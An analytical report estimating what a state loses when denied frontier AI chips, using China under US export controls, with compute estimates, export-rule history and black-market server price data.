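# What it costs a state to lose access to frontier AI chips

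## AI chips, their denial, and what counts as a cost

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which of these chips Chinese companies may buy. China's experience since then is the main evidence on what a state loses when it cannot get the best chips without restriction.

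The size of that loss matters to people who design international agreements on AI. Some of them propose a coalition whose members trade frontier chips with one another and withhold them from everyone else, so that staying out costs a government more than joining. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate, a club whose members put tariffs on countries outside it. The exclusion penalty is what a state loses when it is denied chips, compared with the same state having access. The coalition attracts members only if this penalty exceeds what joining costs them, such as inspections or limits on their own AI companies. This requirement is called the participation condition.

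### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for drawing images, does thousands. Nvidia has since added circuits specialised for this work, called tensor cores. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces their history. Each tensor core of the 2017 generation could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications with their additions.

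Training builds a model. The developer runs an enormous amount of data through it, measures the errors and adjusts the weights, repeating this for weeks or months on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Inference is running the finished model for users or for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A single request takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the requests keep coming, and the total rises with the number of people and agents using the model.

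A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it can read memory as well as how fast it can do arithmetic, because a model's weights have to move from memory to the circuits that multiply them. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights that produces its answer one word-fragment at a time must read all 70 gigabytes for each fragment. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023, reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so it can give a single user at most 48 fragments a second, with more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle. Serving many users together uses more of that capacity, because each read of the weights is shared among them. Training processes very large batches of data, so arithmetic more often limits its speed.

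High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor, eases this bottleneck, but China produces little of it. The bottleneck is also getting worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 127-fold in a decade, while memory size and bandwidth grow about eightfold.

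Analysts convert different kinds of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) so they can add them up. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, follows the research group Epoch AI's method of dividing a chip's rated peak speed on eight-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, is about 0.3 H100e, and a B200, which shipped in volume in 2025, is about 2.5.

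H100e doesn't account for memory, the links between chips, or software. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how much this can matter. It rates only 0.15 H100e, but its memory moves 4 terabytes a second, so in the example above it would produce about 57 fragments a second, compared with 48 for the H100. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably the stronger chip for inference, but still uses H100e for lack of a better unit. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that combines raw speed with memory and communication between chips. Most existing estimates of China's computing power still use H100e, so they are more reliable for training than for inference.

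### What the United States has withheld from China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. The rules, described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), required exporters to get a licence to sell China the most powerful chips. Exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made advanced memory, or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and BIS would refuse by default if the factory was Chinese-owned. The limit on chips applied only to those with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia easily avoided it by slowing the links while keeping the arithmetic speed roughly the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, so Chinese buyers lost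 rather little for a year.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 with rules announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It dropped link speed as a test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, meaning performance per unit of silicon area. It also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. These rules took the A800 and H800 off the market. The new tests did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could still offer the H20, which had plenty of it but only about 15% of the arithmetic performance of its contemporary, the H200. Chinese firms therefore lost far more in training than in inference.

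The next restriction targeted memory. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two (Nvidia 2025, stock-exchange filing). Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia 2025, results published in May). Chinese firms still had the chips they had already installed, domestic chips, and any they could rent abroad or smuggle in.

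In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export chips of the H200's class to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The class covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, and an H100's TPP is a little under 16,000. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips first. Chips above these limits, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation at full strength, stayed under the presumption of denial. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to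 3.54-fold.

US permission brought China few chips at first. In July, more Chinese buyers had US licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*), but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November, without giving a reason, that shipments had ended.

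Throughout this period, Chinese developers could rent the chips they could not buy. Quartz (2026) reported that guidance of 31 May 2026 reaffirmed that sellers need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. A Chinese developer could still rent computing in a data centre that someone else owned. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts that too. Its stated aim is to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s,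 and networked sites that operate as a unit count as one. Smaller rentals are still allowed. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for US-headquartered users.

A state can lose access to chips it buys, chips it rents and the tools to make its own, and these losses take effect at different speeds. A ban on sales leaves installed chips running, so the state falls behind only as other countries add newer chips and its own wear out. Rented computing can disappear within weeks, and although the renter stops paying, it has no hardware to fall back on. Denying chipmaking tools or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has its own entry on the US control list, leaves a state's current computing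 intact but limits how many domestic substitutes it can make in later years. That limit determines whether the loss of purchased chips is temporary or lasting.

One can't simply add these losses together, because the apparent loss from any one measure depends on which other channels were open in the year the data come from. The ban on buying Nvidia's chips hurt less while Chinese firms could rent them in Malaysia, and it hurts more with renting restricted. A chip coalition would presumably try to close every channel at once, which China has never faced.

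### One state in two worlds

The exclusion penalty is a difference between two worlds. If V stands for whatever the state cares about, such as income or security, then

exclusion penalty = V(with access) − V(without access),

with the same state in both terms. Analysts can observe only one of the two worlds and must estimate the other.

Comparing China with the United States is easier than estimating what China would have had with access to chips, but it doesn't measure the loss from denial. Chinese companies would differ from American ones even with unrestricted access, because they have different budgets, customers, engineers and electricity supplies. Suppose the leading state has 100 units of computing power and the excluded state has 20, but would have bought enough chips to reach 50 if it had access. The leading state has five times as much computing power, a gap of 80 units. The loss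 from denial is 30 units, or 60% of what the excluded state would have had, and the other 50 units of the gap would exist without export controls.

An estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, is closer to the right form because it compares the same two countries in the same year under different export policies. IFP calculated that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it banned all exports of AI chips and no smuggling took place, but less than four times as much if it approved sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. A parallel calculation for unrestricted sales of the H200 gave a US advantage of 1.2 to 6.7 times, depending on how much Chinese companies wanted to buy and how widely developers adopt four-bit arithmetic. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about what would happen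 if China had access.

China's own import policy makes the exclusion penalty harder to measure. US policy allowed case-by-case sales of H200s to China in the first half of 2026, and China's import licensing probably accounts for some of the shortfall in deliveries. That shortfall is not part of the penalty if Beijing would have kept foreign chips out anyway to give Huawei and other domestic makers a market, but some of it is if Beijing acted because it expected Washington to cut supply again. The published record does not separate the two motives.

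Losing access also changes the domestic industry. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, long complained that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives, as Fortune (2025) reported. To the extent that he was right, China makes chips it would not have made with access, and its net loss of computing power is smaller than the computing power of the chips it was denied. The subsidies and engineering work that went into those substitutes still count as costs of losing access.

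### From chips to income and security

Governments want AI chips for the income and security they can bring. Estimates of the harm from losing access therefore cover three steps: how losing chips affects a state's usable compute, how compute affects the capability of its models and how much they are used, and how those affect its income and security.

A state's usable compute is less than the total rated performance of its chips. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so ChinaTalk is unsure how many of them can work in large clusters. It is also unsure whether Chinese-made chips perform as advertised. Because companies rent compute from one another, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses for research, training and inference from the compute it owns.

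Capability and volume depend on different features of the chip stock. The most capable model a country can train depends on how much compute one developer can bring together. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China could match American training runs from a much smaller stock by concentrating it. The argument is sound for training, though it gets harder to sustain as the largest runs grow, but it does not apply to inference. Chips that a government gathers for a training run cannot serve hospitals or software companies at the same time, so a state could keep its best model near the frontier and still have far too little computing power to use it widely. Better algorithms and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) can offset part of the loss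 at this stage.

The uncertainties in each step of the estimate multiply. If usable compute could be half or double its central estimate, and its effect on income a third or three times its own, the final figure could be off by a factor of six in either direction.

Income and security also call for different comparisons. Income depends mostly on how much AI a state's own firms and agencies can use, and a rival's extra chips reduce it little. To estimate lost income, an analyst therefore needs to know how much computing power the excluded state has and how much more it would have had otherwise. Military advantage depends on how a state compares with its rivals, so a ratio such as 31 to 1 is directly relevant to security. When factories are at capacity, supplying chips to one state also leaves fewer for the other. IFP points out that producing H200s for China would compete with Blackwell chips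 for the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

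## How much computing power China has without free access

Estimating the exclusion penalty requires knowing how much computing power the excluded state has, but nobody publishes a reliable number for China. Nvidia reports its legal sales there, but smuggled chips go unreported, and the four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

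ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power in the spring of 2026. Aqib Zakaria counted the chips China had obtained, while Nick Corvino worked backwards from the AI models China trains and runs. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's count has four parts.

| Source of computing power | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
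| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access (chips rented abroad) | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, and for most of the period they sold China models designed for that market, so there is little doubt where those chips went. Nearly 1.5 million H20s make up about half of the legal total, even though each counts for only 0.15 H100e. The A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022 are harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, but they add only about 62,000 H100e, so even a large error in that figure would change the total little. The count predates the H200s that reached China later in 2026.

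Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic chips, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, add 204,000 H100e. Zakaria took the Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, and considers the domestic total more reliable than the totals for smuggling and renting because company reports support it. Some of the smaller makers' figures run only to mid-2025, so their total is probably a little too low. A bigger problem is that the conversion to H100e relies on the speeds that manufacturers advertise.

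Zakaria based his estimate of smuggled chips on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, of 140,000 chips in 2024. He then ran a simulation for 2025, drawing each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. News of one alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips had raised that median by 30%, from 240,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total for smuggling through 2025, 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates' ranges overlap almost entirely. Using Epoch's median would raise China's overall total to about 3 million.

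Remote access is the largest part of the count and the least well supported. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, the most important of which is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria then multiplied the result to account for unreported rentals. The multiplier is a guess, and there is very little evidence to check it against.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set lower and upper limits on the computing power that Chinese companies rent. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), comes from rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips that went to China or to companies that don't rent them out left about 16 million, removing the capacity that American frontier developers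 use left 11 million, and adjusting for smaller buyers left 9 million. That is the most Chinese companies could conceivably have rented, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower limit. Even the lower limit would add more than 60% to the computing power that Chinese companies own.

The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide for the uncertainties that Zakaria included. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, so the range matches a case in which all four parts are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some of the errors are probably related, because a Chinese company that can rent chips freely has less reason to buy smuggled ones. Neither range accounts for the chance that the remote-access multiplier is badly wrong.

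Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e, through a Japanese cloud company. Zakaria doubts that rented chips are suitable for such runs because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. But this delay seems to matter little, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with one another, inside the same data centre. The developer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished weights. China's limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

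Rented chips are often newer than anything Chinese companies can legally buy, so losing them would hurt training more than their share of China's total computing power suggests. Carnegie Endowment found that many of the Chinese customers in Southeast Asia had reserved capacity for five to seven years. It is unclear whether those contracts can continue under the US rule of November 2026. If all remote access ended, which goes beyond the rule's aim, China's computing power would fall by 36% to about 1.8 million H100e, based on ChinaTalk's numbers.

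### Working backwards from use

Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk begins with inference. He lists the uses of AI in China, from chatbots and video generation to shopping recommendations and surveillance, and estimates that together they use 237,000 H100e around the clock. The largest use, at 50,000 H100e, is businesses calling AI models from their own software. He set it at 40% of his estimate for American businesses, because Chinese companies have built AI less deeply into their work. He is least confident in his figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems. The estimate for 300 million casual users sending a few short queries a day is only about 1,000 H100e.

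Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some in reserve for peaks. Corvino assumes they are in use 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.

For training, Corvino starts with the one large run for which a Chinese company has disclosed the computing time. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on H800 chips to train its V3 model, and Corvino adds 50% because he thinks Chinese developers understate what they use. He scales this up to 20 organisations of different sizes and adds video, image and self-driving models, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so the total would require 128,000 H100e.

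Inference and training together come to about 558,000 H100e, only a fifth of the final estimate. To get the rest, Corvino assumes that just 20% of all the chips China has obtained are working at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

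The close match between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence. Neither writer knew the other's result, so neither adjusted an estimate to fit. But any utilisation rate between about 12% and 30% would have put Corvino's total inside Zakaria's range, and there is little evidence for choosing 20% over 15% or 25%. Together, the two methods support a figure in the low millions, but they don't support 2.8 million over 2 million or 4 million.

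Corvino also seems to count some idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips in use at a given moment, it already accounts for inference chips that sit idle at night, yet he applies it to a number he has already raised to account for them. Dividing only the chips running, about 271,000 H100e with training averaged over the year, by 20% gives 1.4 million. A rate of 20% is also hard to believe for the third of the supply-side total that Chinese companies rent, because they would be paying for chips that sat idle four-fifths of the time.

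A demand-side estimate is also a limited guide to the exclusion penalty, because it measures only what Chinese companies run on the chips they have. If they ration access or postpone experiments because chips are scarce, the total leaves out that unmet demand, which is a large part of the penalty.

### Owned, located and rented

Other published figures for China look much lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies. ChinaTalk's total implies that they could use more than 12.5% of it. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts.

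Epoch AI's 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's numbers for the same chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Adding smaller Chinese chipmakers and smuggled chips brings the total to 1.8 million, or 9%, and adding remote access brings it to 2.8 million, or 14%. The two sources' estimates for the chips they both count are close, but ChinaTalk took much of its data on those chips from Epoch AI, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

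Newer figures, from October 2026, count computing power by where the chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs records and Chinese production, which found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share is close to the 9% that ChinaTalk's count implies for chips inside the country. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are slower on average, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

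By these shares, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, the same ratio Dan Wang gives in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses nine to one. Ratios based on location leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Japan, and count any they rent in the United States as American. According to ChinaTalk's numbers, remote access raises the computing power available to Chinese companies by more than half, so the gap between what American and Chinese companies use is smaller than seven to one.

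The totals for the end of 2025 are quickly going out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that new global computing capacity is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of computing power in the chips it makes with Google, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power installed in China that spring.

### The Chinese government's total

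The Chinese government's own total for the country's AI computing power was 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to an official speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's count. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, but the total is hard to interpret without knowing how precise each calculation is. AI chips typically do twice as many calculations a second on eight-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the total for the same chips can double depending on which kind is counted.

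By the rating used in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit calculations a second. It manages half that, about 990 trillion, with 16-bit numbers. The official total is therefore worth:

- 1,590 exaflops ÷ 1,979 teraflops ≈ 800,000 H100e, if it refers to eight-bit calculations;
- 1,590 exaflops ÷ 990 teraflops ≈ 1.6 million H100e, if it refers to 16-bit ones.

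An earlier official total suggests that the December total is 16-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops in June 2025 and labels the figure as 16-bit. If the December total is also 16-bit, China doubled its capacity in six months and far exceeded the 1,037 exaflops that the research firm IDC had projected for the end of the year. If the December total is eight-bit, China added almost nothing in the second half of 2025, because 788 exaflops at 16 bits is equivalent to 1,576 at eight. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's output over the period.

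The 16-bit reading also fits ChinaTalk's count better. Zakaria's numbers for chips inside China come to 1.4 million H100e without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them, and the 16-bit figure of 1.6 million lies between the two. The eight-bit reading would put the official total below the total for just the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that China obtained openly. The government's count may cover different machines, however.

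### How much of the gap is due to denial

Part of the seven-to-one gap would exist without export controls, because Chinese AI companies have less revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

But weak revenue is partly a result of the chip shortage. A company without enough chips can't serve more customers, and it can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Chinese investment under export controls is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies would invest without them. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the chip bans. It also reports that three Chinese companies ordered more than $16 billion of H20s. A journalist who visited Moonshot and other Chinese developers concluded in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China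 visit* that a lack of computing power was holding them back.

These accounts show that Chinese companies would buy more chips, but not how many more. Estimating that requires a scenario in which China has access. IFP, which favours strict controls, has published the most detailed scenarios. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. IFP gets the lower figure by assuming eight-bit calculations, and the higher one by assuming that developers make full use of four-bit calculations, which only newer chips can do.

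IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives the inputs for an earlier version of this calculation. It counts chips in B300s, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, each worth about 2.5 H100e. IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and sell three-quarters of them to US buyers. It expected Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. That would give the United States 5.17 million, or 31 times as many as China.

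This baseline assumes a ban with no leaks. In IFP's alternative scenario, smugglers get 4% of American output into China, and the advantage falls from 31 to 11.7. Neither number includes remote access. The range of 21 to 49 therefore fairly describes what a coalition might achieve if it closed every route, but it overstates China's disadvantage so far.

The scenarios with access depend mostly on how much China would buy. In its cautious case, IFP assumes that Chinese companies would take 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, because China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That would add 1.13 million B300-equivalents to China's supply and reduce the American advantage to fourfold. But American cloud companies have expanded greatly since 2022, and Chinese companies would have had to increase their spending just as fast to keep the same share, which is doubtful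 given their revenues.

IFP's lower extreme for unlimited H200 sales, an American advantage of only 1.2 times, is much less plausible. IFP calculates that a training cluster built from H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. Chinese buyers would therefore have to spend roughly a quarter more than American buyers to get within a factor of 1.2 of the United States (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). IFP allows for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies, but that would not be enough for China's AI industry, which has a fraction of the American industry's revenue, to outspend it.

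The table below keeps IFP's production figures and varies how much China would have bought. The first row uses IFP's assumption, and the second uses half that amount. In the third, China's supply of new chips would be a tenth of America's, roughly in line with the revenue gap. The last two columns show the share of its potential new computing power that China loses, first under a ban with no smuggling and then with IFP's 4% smuggling rate.

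| China's purchases with access | US advantage with access | Loss, no leaks | Loss, 4% smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 87% | 66% |
| 13% of Nvidia's planned output | 7.1 times | 77% | 39% |
| Enough to reach a tenth of US supply | 10 times | 68% | 14% |

With no leaks, China loses at least two-thirds of its potential new computing power in every row, because its own production is so small that even modest purchases would multiply its supply. The doubts about Chinese demand therefore matter much more if the ban leaks than if a coalition can close every route. With leaks, the loss ranges from 14% to 66%, and remote access would reduce it further.

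Most of the absolute gap in computing power between China and the United States would exist even if China had free access to chips, because American companies buy so many. In the first row, a leak-proof ban reduces China's computing power by 1.13 million B300-equivalents, or 23% of the gap of 5 million. In the third row, the share is 7%. The percentages in the table are the relevant ones for China's decision about joining a coalition.

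These calculations assume that Chinese production would be the same with or without access. IFP argues that this is realistic because Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand, so imports would add to their output rather than replace it. Even if imports replaced all Chinese production, the loss in the first row would fall only from 87% to 85%. IFP's production figure is consistent with a later estimate by Epoch AI that Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

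IFP's assumption that China would let the chips in has held up less well. In late 2025, IFP expected Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or to shrink, and noted that none applied to the H200. Beijing then allowed H200 imports only case by case. If Beijing would have done this even with a guaranteed supply, the lower rows of the table are closer to the truth. But if it limited imports because it feared another cut-off, a coalition that offered its members secure access might see demand closer to IFP's 26%.

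The percentages also apply only to one year's new chips. Chips already installed keep running, so a complete ban would take time to have its full effect, though not very long at the current pace of growth. If the United States started with seven times China's computing power, expanded its total 2.5-fold a year and added 31 times as much as China each year, it would have about 13 times China's computing power after one year and 20 times after two.

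## What prices for restricted chips reveal

Black-market prices give a government some idea of what missing chips were worth, which a count of the chips does not. A company that pays twice the American price for a smuggled server must expect to earn at least that much from it. The price premium is how much more a restricted chip costs in the excluded state than on the open market.

### The price record

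The most widely quoted price is for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which began shipping in September 2025. Smuggled chips were still plentiful that year, and markups were modest. In July, the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reported that servers with eight B200s, the B300's predecessor, sold in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above the standard price. By late 2025, a B300 server in China cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $590,000), industry sources told Reuters (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The American price was then about $500,000, so Chinese buyers paid less than 20% extra.

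Prices rose sharply after March 2026, when US authorities charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, over an alleged scheme to supply Chinese buyers. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own smuggling investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. By April, Pan and colleagues found, the B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million), compared with $550,000 in the United States. By summer it cost more than 8 million yuan. Demand was also growing, with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu each reporting that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

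The steepest increase came in the autumn. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), followed brokers looking for B300s in Shenzhen. Sellers there were asking more than 15 million yuan in September for a server available immediately, and more than 17 million on 10 October. On 9 November, Downing (2026) put the price at $2.8 million in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Later that month, Ferreira (2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. In *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, 方 (2026) cites the latest figure, $3 million, from the South China Morning Post.

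The table below converts these prices into a premium per chip. It uses an American price of $500,000 per server for late 2025 and $550,000 for every later date.

| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $11,000 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $56,000 |
| Summer 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $69,000 |
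| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $210,000 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $250,000 |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $280,000 |
| 26 November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | $360,000 |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | $310,000 |

Sources disagree about the American price. Caijing also uses $550,000, but the Financial Times puts it at about $400,000, a figure that Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* also repeats. The lower figure is for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, and the other sources may be pricing machines with more memory or storage. An American price of $400,000 would make the summer premium about $88,000 per chip instead of $69,000.

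Chinese taxes also distort the comparison. American prices normally exclude sales tax, but a Chinese contract that Caijing saw included tax. The standard value-added tax on such imports is 13%. If the April price of 7 million yuan included tax, the premium before tax was about a quarter smaller than in the table. On the same assumption, the premium for late 2025 would almost disappear.

Buyers who could wait paid much less than the autumn prices in the table. The early-September contract offered B300 servers at 10.3 million yuan each for delivery in four to eight weeks, about a third below the price for immediate delivery. But these buyers risked not getting their servers. One broker described a seller who agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and then finds another buyer willing to pay 13 million. Even after paying the first buyer a 30% penalty of 2.1 million, the seller makes 3.9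 million more by breaking the contract.

Older chips have also become more expensive, which suggests that Chinese companies are short of computing power in general, not just the newest chips. Tom's Hardware reports that servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by summer. A server with eight A100s has about an eighth of the computing power of a B300 server. Its price rose from a twentieth of the B300 server's price to about a thirteenth, so the older server's price grew faster than the newer one's.

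Rental prices have risen less. In April, companies that could no longer afford to buy a B300 server were paying up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent one on a one-year contract, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. By summer, according to the Financial Times, renting in China cost at least as much as in the United States. It had previously been cheaper because smuggled chips were available.

### From the premium to the buyers' loss

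The price of a smuggled chip shows what it is worth to the marginal buyer, who would drop out if the price rose any further. Part of the premium pays smugglers for the risk of prosecution. The price doesn't include other drawbacks for the buyer, such as the lack of service from Nvidia. Pan and colleagues also report that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. A company that pays $125,000 for a smuggled B300 would presumably pay more for one with a warranty and no legal risk.

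An analyst can't estimate the total loss from the premium alone, because most of that loss may fall on companies that no longer buy the chips. The estimate also requires the number of chips Chinese companies still buy and the number they would have bought at the American price. The first number is uncertain, and the second can only be assumed.

This example uses the April premium of $56,250 per chip and assumes that Chinese companies buy 100,000 chips in a year instead of the 1 million they would have bought with access. These quantities are illustrative, but they are close to published figures. IFP assumed that China would buy the equivalent of 1.13 million B300s, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is equivalent to about 125,000.

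Companies that still buy lose the whole premium on every chip, because they pay $125,000 for something that would otherwise have cost $68,750. Companies that stop buying don't pay the premium, but they lose whatever profit the chips would have brought them. Each of the 900,000 chips they go without was worth at least $68,750 to them, or they would not have bought it at the American price, and less than $125,000, or they would still be buying. If demand is linear, meaning that purchases fall by the same number of chips for each extra dollar in price, these values are spread evenly between the two prices. The average loss on a chip that nobody buys is then half the premium:

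buyers' loss = premium × chips still bought + ½ × premium × chips no longer bought.

In the example:

- $56,250 × 100,000 ≈ $5.6 billion on chips still bought;
- ½ × $56,250 × 900,000 ≈ $25.3 billion on chips no longer bought.

The total is about $31 billion for one year's purchases, spread over the working life of the chips. More than four-fifths of it comes from chips that Chinese companies don't buy. Multiplying the premium by the number of smuggled chips, both of which can be estimated from the black market, would leave out that part of the total.

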